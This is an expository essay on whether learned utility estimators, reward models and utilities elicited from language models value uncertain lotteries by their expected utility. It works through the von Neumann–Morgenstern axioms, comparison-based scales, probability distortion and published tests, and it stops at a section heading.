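# Probability weighting and expected-value consistency in learned utility estimators

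## What does it mean for a learned utility estimator to value a lottery by its expected utility?

A learned utility estimator is a model that takes a description of a situation and gives a number for how good the situation is, or a scale of such numbers that researchers fit to a model's choices. The numbers matter most when someone has to choose between courses of action, and courses of action rarely have certain results. A surgeon who recommends an operation is in effect offering the patient a *lottery*, which in decision theory means a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The standard theory of rational choice values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, its *expected utility*. With L for a lottery, o for an outcome and E for the probability-weighted average, the condition is:

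U(L) = E[U(o)]

An estimator that values lotteries by their expected utility scores "a 50% chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of no change" exactly halfway between its score for full recovery and its score for no change. The usual ways of training such estimators do not guarantee this.

### Probability as arithmetic, probability as words

A hand-built system can be designed to value a lottery by its expected utility. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that carries out Jeremy Bentham's "moral arithmetic". It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone counting equally. For each person an action affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored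 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products.

Suppose an outing is very likely (0.8) to be somewhat pleasurable (+1) for Ana and somewhat likely (0.5) to be very displeasurable (−2) for Ben. The outing's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.2. If Ben's bad time becomes "not very likely" (0.2), the score rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

This calculation is crude. Jeremy has no input for duration, which a fuller calculation would multiply in as a third factor. Its highest likelihood is 0.8, so it cannot represent a certain outcome. Each person gets a single level of pleasure, and the remaining probability adds nothing to the total. Still, we know how Jeremy uses probability without running an experiment, because it multiplies probability by pleasure. Halving the probability halves the contribution, whatever the pleasure.

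The next system from the same group, MedEthEx, has no separate input for likelihood. Anderson and colleagues gave up on the single utilitarian sum, mainly because most ethicists think it can permit violations of individual rights. MedEthEx instead learns from four expert-judged cases when a doctor should press a patient who has refused treatment. Its inputs are levels of satisfaction or violation of a duty. On the duty to avoid harm, −2 means that the action will *likely* cause severe preventable harm, so likelihood is part of the level's definition, and no level represents a severe but improbable harm.

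An estimator that reads text has no separate input for probability. It receives "90%" as a few characters, like any other part of the text. The network may have learned to use those characters as a multiplier. It may instead have learned that sentences containing the word "risk" tend to describe unpleasant situations, or its score may depend only on the most vivid outcome. Finding out which requires scoring the lottery and each of its outcomes separately, then comparing the lottery's score with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' scores, because the network's design doesn't reveal what it has learned.

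### Three kinds of estimator

Scenario scorers learn from ranked descriptions. The clearest example is the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements collected from paid crowdworkers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset. A worker wrote a pair of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would think they were for the person in them. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded sets with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs. In one pair, learning that you have cancer on your birthday ranks above learning it on your wedding day. The researchers then tuned language models to output one number per scenario and measured how often the numbers ordered a pair correctly. Neither the training nor the test compares a lottery's score with the scores of its outcomes.

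The usual method of training chatbots on human feedback uses a reward model, a network that scores responses. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the network learns to give that response the higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model scores responses rather than states of the world, so if a response advises taking a gamble, its score may reflect its tone or clarity as much as the gamble. But this later training raises the *average* score over many sampled responses, so developers do average these scores, whether or not the scores are suitable for averaging.

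The third kind, elicited utilities, is fitted to a language model's choices and has no scoring network. Researchers ask the model many questions of the form "which of these do you prefer?", record how often it picks each option, and fit a number to every option so that the numbers reproduce the choice frequencies. They usually fit either the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes logistic noise in the choices, or the Thurstonian model, which assumes Gaussian noise. This method is especially useful for the present question because an option can itself be a lottery, so the lottery gets its own fitted number, which can be compared with the numbers for its outcomes.

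### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of an amount, such as dollars or lives. A 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $50. An agent that values every lottery over some amount at its expected value is *risk neutral* about that amount.

Expected utility averages the utilities of the amounts rather than the amounts themselves, so it can lead to very different choices from expected value. The standard illustration, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. A ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000 ducats costs 9,000 ducats. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a risk-neutral buyer would buy it. Bernoulli thought buying it was sensible for a rich man and foolish for a pauper, because each further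 ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

Taking utility to be the square root of wealth reproduces both verdicts. A man with only 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if he keeps them. If he spends them all on the ticket, he ends up with either 20,000 ducats or nothing, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 141.4 = 70.7, so he should refuse. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000, and buying the ticket raises his expected utility to about 1,000.5, so he should buy. For someone with no other wealth, the ticket is worth the same as a certain 5,000 ducats, since the square root of 5,000 is also 70.7. This amount is the ticket's *certainty equivalent*, and it is half the ticket's expected value.

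### The axioms

The best-known argument for averaging utilities is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts with preferences between lotteries and places four conditions on them.

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Example:* asked to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, the agent has an answer, even if the answer is "equally good".
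- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. *Example:* someone who would swap tea for coffee and coffee for cocoa, and then pay to swap cocoa back for tea, ends up with the same tea and less money.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Example:* people cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which accepts a minute chance of death for a small gain.
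- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. *Example:* anyone who prefers a bicycle to a book should prefer a 30% chance of the bicycle to a 30% chance of the book, with nothing otherwise.

The bicycle example sounds too obvious to need stating, but independence is the axiom that people most famously break.

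The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theorem that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some utility function on outcomes ranks every lottery by its expected utility. An estimator that outputs one fixed number per description automatically satisfies completeness and transitivity, because any two numbers can be compared and numerical order has no cycles. Whether it ranks lotteries by expected utility therefore depends on continuity and independence. Utilities elicited from a language model are different, because the model's raw choices can be cyclic and the fitting procedure will still return a consistent scale.

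The utility function in the theorem is unique only up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant gives another function that represents the same preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. The preferences determine that Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whatever zero point and unit are chosen.

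Any looser transformation, even one that keeps the outcomes in the same order, can change which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the same outcomes are instead worth 2, 4 and 8, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Two scenario scorers could differ in this way and get identical marks on the ETHICS test, yet their scores would lead to opposite decisions about the umbrella.

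The equation U(L) = E[U(o)] is therefore a stricter condition than the axioms, because it restricts the numbers an estimator assigns to lotteries as well as their order. Suppose an estimator outputs the square of each lottery's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranks every lottery correctly, but it scores a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes at 0.25, where the equation requires 0.5. Its preferences still satisfy the axioms, and taking the square root of each score makes the scores satisfy the equation. Whether a scale learned from comparisons satisfies the equation depends as much on the training data and the noise model as on the lotteries.

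There is also the matter of where the probabilities come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have their probabilities printed on them, and most descriptions of situations do not. "I learned that I have cancer" leaves the stage and the prognosis open, so it is an *implicit lottery*, an uncertain event for which the model must supply the probabilities. Richard Jeffrey extended the averaging rule to such cases in the 1960s. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* state his axiom for two incompatible possibilities A and B:

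U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A given A or B) + U(B) × P(B given A or B)

Say a picnic in Alder Park is worth 80 and one in Buckeye Park is worth 40. If Alder is nine times as likely as Buckeye, then "the picnic is in Alder Park or Buckeye Park" is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. When an estimator's score for such a sentence looks wrong, the averaging or the probabilities may be at fault, and the score alone does not show which.

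### Risk aversion, distorted probabilities and wording

An estimator can score a sure $40 above a coin flip for $100 and still value lotteries by their expected utility. This kind of risk aversion comes from a utility function that flattens as the amount grows. Expected utility theory allows a utility function of any shape, but no further penalty for risk once the outcomes are expressed as utilities.

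We therefore need to know what an estimator's numbers are supposed to measure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates two meanings of "utility" that people still confuse. In ethics the word often means welfare, while in decision theory it means whatever an agent's choices aim at, all things considered. If a score measures welfare and was obtained independently of any lottery, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still be risk averse about welfare, by maximising the expectation of a concave function of it. Jeremy is risk neutral about pleasure because its designers made it so. People disagree about whether a welfare estimator should be risk neutral about welfare, and about expected utility theory itself, which has rivals.

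Distorting probabilities is a separate fault, in which the agent replaces the stated probability p with a decision weight w(p), treating a 1% chance, for example, as though it were 5%. This violates expected utility theory. Changing only the probability while holding the outcomes fixed distinguishes this fault from a curved utility function. With a prize worth 100 and a consolation worth 0, every ten percentage points of probability should add ten to the score, whether the chance rises from 0 to 10%, from 40 to 50% or from 90 to 100%. Curvature changes the prize's utility but cannot make some of those steps larger than others.

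Dependence on wording is a third, separate issue. In the theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so two sentences that express the same list should get the same score. For example, "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" describe the same lottery. A 25% chance of a prize is also the same lottery as a coin flip for entry into a draw with a 50% chance of winning that prize, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that lotteries over lotteries reduce to simple ones by the laws of probability.

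A difference in scores may not be a fault of wording, though. The same lecture notes describe Emily, who was indifferent between a red mug and a blue one, bought the red one, and then refused £1 to swap it for the blue one. She is inconsistent if only mugs have utilities, but not if giving up something she owns is part of the outcome. Two texts that look like paraphrases can also describe different outcomes, so a consistent estimator may score them differently.

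### Three estimators and two lotteries

Suppose an estimator scores three outcomes of an illness at 0 (no improvement), 60 (partial recovery) and 100 (full recovery). Two treatments lead to either full recovery or no improvement, one with a 50% chance of full recovery and the other with a 90% chance. The table gives the scores from three possible estimators that give the three outcomes these same scores. The consistent estimator scores each lottery by its expected utility. The probability-blind one averages the scores of the outcomes named in the text and ignores the percentages. The certainty-favouring one replaces each probability p with a weight w(p), where w(p) = 0.8p for p below 1 and w(1) = 1.

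| Option | Consistent | Probability-blind | Certainty-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery for sure | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% full recovery, 50% no improvement | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 90% full recovery, 10% no improvement | 90 | 50 | 72 |

The probability-blind estimator values the coin flip correctly, so it would pass a test that used only 50/50 lotteries. However, it ranks a sure partial recovery above a 90% chance of a full one.

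The certainty-favouring estimator is harder to detect from rankings because it puts the three options in the same order as the consistent one. The consistent estimator ranks the treatment above a sure partial recovery once the chance of full recovery passes 60%, but the certainty-favouring one does so only once it passes 75%. Someone who saw only these rankings could attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion and conclude that the certainty-favouring estimator's utility for partial recovery is 75.

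Comparing lotteries with no sure option rules that reading out. The certainty-favouring estimator scores a sure partial recovery at 60, above a 70% chance of full recovery at 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. When both chances are halved, a 50% chance of partial recovery scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24 and a 35% chance of full recovery scores 0.8 × 0.35 × 100 = 28, so the ranking reverses. If no improvement is worth 0 and full recovery is worth 100, the first ranking requires partial recovery to be worth more than 70 and the second requires it to be worth less than 70, so no assignment of utilities can produce both rankings by expected utility.

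## Can a scale learned from comparisons be averaged over probabilities?

In the illness example, the three outcomes already had scores of 0, 60 and 100. A scorer trained on rankings has to learn such numbers, but rankings of sure outcomes determine only that the score for partial recovery lies between the other two.

Suppose one estimator scores a worst, a middle and a best outcome at 0, 1 and 4, and another scores them at 0, 1 and 1.5. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but whether a coin flip between the worst and the best ranks above the middle outcome depends on the scale. The coin flip's expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 on the first scale and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on the second, while the middle outcome scores 1 on both.

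The same thing can happen with any three outcomes in strict order. To compare the middle outcome with a lottery over the other two, we need to know where it lies between them, but a ranking allows any position. On the first scale it is a quarter of the way up, so the lottery is better once the chance of the best outcome exceeds 25%. On the second it is two thirds of the way up, so that chance must exceed two thirds.

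None of this matters to someone who only wants the best of several finished responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that, for improving responses, it is enough to learn the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that order is no longer enough when actions have uncertain results.

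A chatbot is a kind of lottery, because it gives different responses with different probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only judgments of which response is better can always find the most preferred available model. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a second model has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but it is much worse overall if the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic gain is worth 0.2.

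### The ETHICS utilitarianism task

The utilitarianism task in ETHICS (2020) was an early attempt to learn a utility function for everyday situations described in text, and it used only rankings. Workers wrote and ranked scenarios in small sets. In some sets, the scenarios share a first sentence, so that a model has to pick up on small differences. Seven other workers then re-ranked each neighbouring pair, and the researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with all of its comparisons. This produced about 23,000 pairs.

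For a pair in which scenario s₁ ranks above scenario s₂, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network to minimise

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the better scenario leads by 1, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. For three outcomes, scores of 0, 10 and 20 give a lower loss than either 0, 1 and 4 or 0, 1 and 1.5, and they put the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two. In practice the gaps stop growing because training ends, because large network weights are penalized, and because some distinctions are harder to learn than others, but none of these factors is a measure of how much better one scenario is than another.

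The test also measured only whether the model ordered each pair correctly, so guessing would get half the pairs right. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 81.9% of ordinary test pairs right and 67.4% of a harder set, which the researchers built from examples that smaller models tended to get wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons for collecting rankings instead of numerical ratings. A coarse rating scale would not separate nearly equally good scenarios, and utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, for which they cited von Neumann and Morgenstern. The second is a good reason not to ask workers for absolute numbers. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derive affine uniqueness from preferences between lotteries, and a ranking of scenarios determines utilities only up to a monotonic transformation, which is a much weaker form of uniqueness. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues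 (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, a later paper with Hendrycks among its authors, state the weaker form for preferences over outcomes and test lotteries separately.

None of the scenarios printed in the ETHICS paper states a probability. They describe things that have happened to the narrator, and the uncertainty in them is implicit. The closest to a test of how uncertainty affects the scores is a promise made for three different times. The trained RoBERTa-large model scores "My mom told me she would give me $10 today" at 6.3, the same promise for tomorrow at 6.0, and for next month at 4.8. A promise for next month is both later and less certain, so we can't tell from the scores whether the delay or the uncertainty lowered them.

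The published scores also show how averaging a correctly ordered scale can go wrong. The same model scores saving 1,000 lives at 8.8, saving 10,000 at 9.0 and saving a million at 9.338. A one-in-three chance of saving a million people, with 1,000 saved otherwise, then has an expected utility of about 8.98. An agent that maximised expected utility on this scale would choose to save 10,000 for certain, although the gamble saves about 334,000 people on average. The workers were asked how pleasant the scenario is for the person in it, and the scale may be right about that. A rescuer's pleasure probably does level off, though rankings can't establish whether it does so this fast.

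### What a distance on the scale means

Researchers can get more than order out of comparisons if they ask the same question many times and count the answers. The Bradley–Terry model turns those counts into distances. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). It gives the probability that someone picks A over B as

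P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

The ETHICS loss uses the same σ, so ETHICS trained a Bradley–Terry model, but with a single agreed order for each pair instead of the counts.

Adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), so the zero point is arbitrary. The scale of the noise sets the unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from logistic noise with a scale of one, so a difference of 1 between two scores means people pick the better option 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

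The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, treats the utility of each option as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ² (here σ is a standard deviation, not the function above). Then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by one combined standard deviation, the better option wins 84% of the time. The variance describes scatter in the choices, which need not be uncertainty about the outcome.

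On a scale learned from comparisons, distance comes from how often choices flip, whereas on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale it comes from the chance of a better outcome that someone would accept in place of a sure one. These distances can differ greatly. Suppose someone picks $10 over nothing 99% of the time, and $1,000 over $10 also 99% of the time, slipping once in a hundred questions through inattention. Each step then has a length of log 99, or about 4.6, so the Bradley–Terry scores are 0, 4.6 and 9.2, with $10 exactly halfway between nothing and $1,000. Averaging these scores makes a coin flip between $1,000 and nothing worth the same as a sure $10, though almost everyone would prefer the coin flip.

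Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the same objection with responses. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. They add that real preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which gives no frequency to work from. As a check, they asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on ordinary choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the first model was trained on the same kind of answer it was tested on. Dollar amounts also measure utility only if every dollar is worth the same, an assumption that Whitfill and Slocum make but Bernoulli rejected.

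Choices can flip rarely even when the difference in value is small, and often even when it is large. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention to it. An even split may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that raters don't notice. If attention is the same for every pair, it only changes the unit of the scale. If it varies, it distorts the distances between scores and can make the fitted order wrong. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most raters get every pair right. But B's advantage over C is easy to see and A's is hard to see, so the fitted scores put B above A. When no scores reproduce all the choice frequencies, as here, the fitted scores are the closest compromise, with more weight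 on pairs that appear more often, as Pukdee and colleagues show, so the scale depends partly on which questions the researchers happened to ask.

Language models show something similar. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, though the order of preference was much more stable. Averaging therefore depends on the less reliable part of the measurement, the distances between options.

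### When the two scales coincide

The distances are correct if choice frequencies depend only on the difference in *expected utility* between the two options, through the same curve for every pair. Blavatskyy (2008), in *Stochastic utility theorem*, gives axioms under which such a curve exists. Under one of them, which resembles independence, replacing a consequence shared by two lotteries with another in both does not change how often someone picks the first. The theorem allows any curve that never decreases, but Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic one. If the curve is not logistic, the fitted distances will be stretched in some parts of the scale and compressed in others.

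The $10 example breaks this condition because the rate of mistakes doesn't depend on the stakes. For someone whose utility is roughly proportional to money over this range, the step from $10 to $1,000 is about 99 times as large as the step from nothing to $10. A chooser who met the condition would make far fewer mistakes on the larger step.

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. If a rater's errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, unlimited repetitions reveal the distances between options as well as their order, whereas a rater who never errs reveals only the order. They warn that many other kinds of noise do not have this property, so recovering the distances depends on an assumption about how people err.

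Buchanan and Foster read utilities from a language model's *logits*, the internal scores that determine the probability of each next word. They explicitly assume that the logits are a positive affine transformation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with the same unit in every prompt. Comparisons between sure outcomes cannot test this assumption because it is about lotteries, so some of the options must be lotteries.

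### Training on choices that involve risk

The obvious remedy is to train on choices between lotteries, which works if the people choosing weight probabilities as expected utility theory says. If they weight them differently, a learner that assumes expected utility can fit their choices only by distorting its utility estimates.

Suppose a rater assigns a loss of 100 units to a collision and 5 to a detour. The direct route has a 1% chance of a collision, so its expected loss is 1, and a rater who maximised expected utility would take it. A rater who treats 1% as though it were 8% calculates a loss of 8 and picks the detour. A learner that assumes this rater maximises expected utility will infer that the loss from a collision is more than 500, since 1% of anything less would be under 5. It will then accept a certain delay with a loss of 200 to avoid a certain collision, while the rater would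 choose the collision.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study this problem in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of each result: clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness, and collisions. The true reward weights are 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25, in that order. Each action is therefore a lottery over 50 results, and simulated raters compare actions with Bradley–Terry noise.

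Some of the raters maximise expected utility, and the others follow *cumulative prospect theory*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and use decision weights in place of probabilities. The weighting curve in the simulation is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

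| Parameter | What it controls | Tversky–Kahneman rater | "Strong" rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and η | Flattening of gains and losses (1 means none) | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| λ | How much more losses count than gains | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| γ and δ | Distortion of probabilities (1 means none) | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

A 1% chance gets a weight of about 8% when γ is 0.61 and about 12% when γ is 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their values for a different weighting curve, so even the first rater is only loosely modelled on their subjects.

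One learner assumed expected utility, and the other, the joint learner, estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. The researchers measured regret on new scenes, which is how much worse the learner's action was than the rater's. When the raters maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because the extra parameters only slowed learning. With prospect-theory raters, the joint learner's regret fell steadily with more data, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

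Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner may have absorbed the distortion into its reward weights. This is plausible, and the collision example shows how it would happen, but regret doesn't establish it. Even a learner with the right weights would choose differently from a rater who distorts probabilities, and would show regret for that reason alone. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would be a more direct test. The study is also preliminary, with five random seeds, one simulated setting and no human raters.

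### Separating a wrong scale, distorted probabilities and noise

If an estimator's score for a lottery differs from the expected utility of its outcomes, the scale may be wrong, the estimator may distort probabilities, or the difference may be noise. We can check for noise by repeating the question with fresh samples, which averages out random error but not the other two faults. The repeats should also swap the order of the options, because identical repeats won't average out a preference for whichever option comes first.

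The next check is on how the estimator *ranks* lotteries. The estimator that squares expected utility passes, because only its scale is wrong. No rescaling can repair the reversal in the illness example, where halving both chances changed which lottery ranked higher. Unequal steps are weaker evidence of distorted probabilities, because the squaring estimator produces them without distorting probabilities at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, it adds 1 point for the first ten percentage points of a chance at the best outcome and 19 points for the last ten.

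The halving test misses some distortions too. An agent that squares every probability passes it whenever the lotteries offer one prize or nothing, because halving a chance always cuts its weight to a quarter. Catching this agent requires a utility scale that doesn't depend on how the agent weights probabilities. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* describes one way to build such a scale, using an event that the subject considers exactly as likely to happen as not. Both outcomes of a bet on that event carry equal weight, so when the subject is indifferent between two such bets, the probabilities cancel and leave an equality between differences in utility.

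In prospect theory the better side of a coin flip can carry more or less weight than the worse side, so the weights may not cancel. A pair of matched comparisons gets around this:

- A coin flip for $100 or $20 is exactly as good as a flip for $130 or $10.
- A coin flip for $130 or $20 is exactly as good as a flip for $170 or $10.

In the first comparison, going from $100 to $130 on the better side makes up for going from $20 to $10 on the worse side. In the second, going from $130 to $170 makes up for the same loss. The two increases are therefore equal in utility, whatever weight each side carries, so the utility of $130 is halfway between those of $100 and $170. The method doesn't need to assume whether the noise is logistic or Gaussian, because in both models two options are equally good if each is chosen half the time.

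Once $130 is known to be halfway in utility between $100 and $170, the last step is to measure the chance of winning $170 rather than $100 that makes a lottery exactly as good as a sure $130. Under expected utility, that chance is 50%, but the agent that squares probabilities needs about 71%, because 0.71 squared is roughly one half.

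## Do the utilities elicited from language models have the expected-utility property?

Mazeika and colleagues tested the equation U(L) = E[U(o)] by including lotteries among the options that language models chose between, and found that it held more closely for more capable models. This is the most direct evidence that we can average elicited utilities over probabilities. But closer agreement doesn't show that any model uses probabilities correctly, and several later studies cast doubt on whether a model has a single utility scale.

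### The lottery test

The researchers showed each model two short descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also asked it with the options swapped. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

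Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far, refitted the model, and repeated these steps. To check the fit, they used the Thurstonian model to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models.

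The lottery test used lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. Here U(L) is the lottery's own fitted utility, and E[U(o)] is the average of the fitted utilities of $100 and $0. If $0 had a utility of −0.4 and $100 a utility of 0.8, the lottery should have a utility of 0.2. If the utility fitted to the model's choices were 0.05 instead, the absolute error would be 0.15.

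Mazeika and colleagues averaged the absolute errors for each model and found that the mean was lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Implicit lotteries showed a similar trend. The researchers concluded that larger models adhere more closely to the expected-utility property. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend may have levelled off since.

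### What a falling error leaves open

The size of an error means little unless we know the scale of the utilities, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation in a Thurstonian model by the same number also multiplies the error but doesn't change the model's predictions. The fitted utilities in this study ran from about −3 to 3.

Suppose a model's utilities are pure Gaussian noise, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the outcomes in each lottery are selected at random, the mean absolute error on 50/50 lotteries will be about 0.98. A rule that gave every lottery the same average utility would have an error of about 0.56. An error of 0.5 on this scale would therefore be weak evidence that a model averages the utilities of a lottery's outcomes.

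Noise could also explain the trend. Smaller models choose less consistently, and noisy choices increase the error even if a model does not systematically misjudge lotteries. Part of the fall in error may therefore come from larger models choosing more consistently rather than using probabilities better.

The probabilities in the lotteries also matter. The probability-blind estimator from the illness example passes any test that uses only 50/50 lotteries, so detecting it requires lotteries with unequal probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues give a 50/50 lottery as their example, and an average over all lotteries doesn't show how the error changes with the probability.

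A 50/50 lottery can still reveal a distorted scale through a gap between its fitted utility and its expected utility. For the inattentive chooser whose Bradley–Terry scores put $10 halfway between nothing and $1,000, a coin flip for $1,000 would have the same expected utility as $10. The coin flip's fitted utility would be well above that.

The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. The table shows three imaginary estimators that each score four lotteries with a mean absolute error of 10. The last two rows give the slope and offset of the regression line, which is the straight line that best predicts the estimator's score from the lottery's expected utility. An estimator with the expected-utility property has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

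| Lottery's expected utility | Constant penalty | Compressed scores | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 80 | 70 | 65 | 90 |
| **Mean absolute error** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Slope** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Offset** | −10 | 25 | 0 |

These faults would lead to different decisions. The estimator with a constant penalty ranks lotteries correctly against each other, but decisions based on its scores would give up 10 points of expected utility to avoid any uncertainty. The one with compressed scores overvalues bad lotteries and undervalues good ones. Random error favours no particular kind of lottery, and asking more questions may reduce it. The estimator from the illness example, which favours certainty, would have a slope of 0.8 and an offset of 0 on lotteries between full recovery and no improvement.

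A regression still requires the probabilities to vary, and noise in the outcomes' fitted utilities pushes its slope below 1 even if the model chooses consistently. Researchers would have to estimate that noise, for instance by fitting the utilities twice on separate sets of answers, before attributing a low slope to the model.

### States that lead to other states

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states for what they lead to. They wrote 20 two-step Markov processes, in which each state leads to later states with fixed probabilities. Each had two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good end state 70% of the time, and the other 20%.

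If the good ending is worth 100 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about the endings should value the starting states at 70 and 20. The researchers found the end-state rewards that best reproduced the model's utilities for the whole process, and measured the remaining error. This error, which they call the instrumentality loss, fell substantially as models became larger.

The test is useful because its probabilities are lopsided. The probability-blind estimator would value both starting states at 50, and no choice of rewards would make those values fit. As a control, the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with implausible ones. For example, working hard for a promotion made it less likely. The loss stayed high for models of all sizes, which the researchers took as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

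How much this result tells us about averaging depends on whether the models saw the probabilities, which the paper doesn't specify. If they did, a model that used the stated probabilities should have adjusted to the implausible ones, so the high loss is evidence against the models using them. If they didn't, the result concerns the models' own estimates of what hard work leads to, so the starting states are closer to implicit lotteries.

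A simpler explanation is that a model might like descriptions of both hard work and promotions without connecting the two. Its utilities would then fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones, even though it had not averaged over the outcomes. To rule this out, researchers could vary the stated chance of promotion in small steps and check whether the utility of the starting state rises in proportion.

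### Do the choices satisfy the axioms?

Axiom tests avoid the problem of units, because they check the model's choices directly against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

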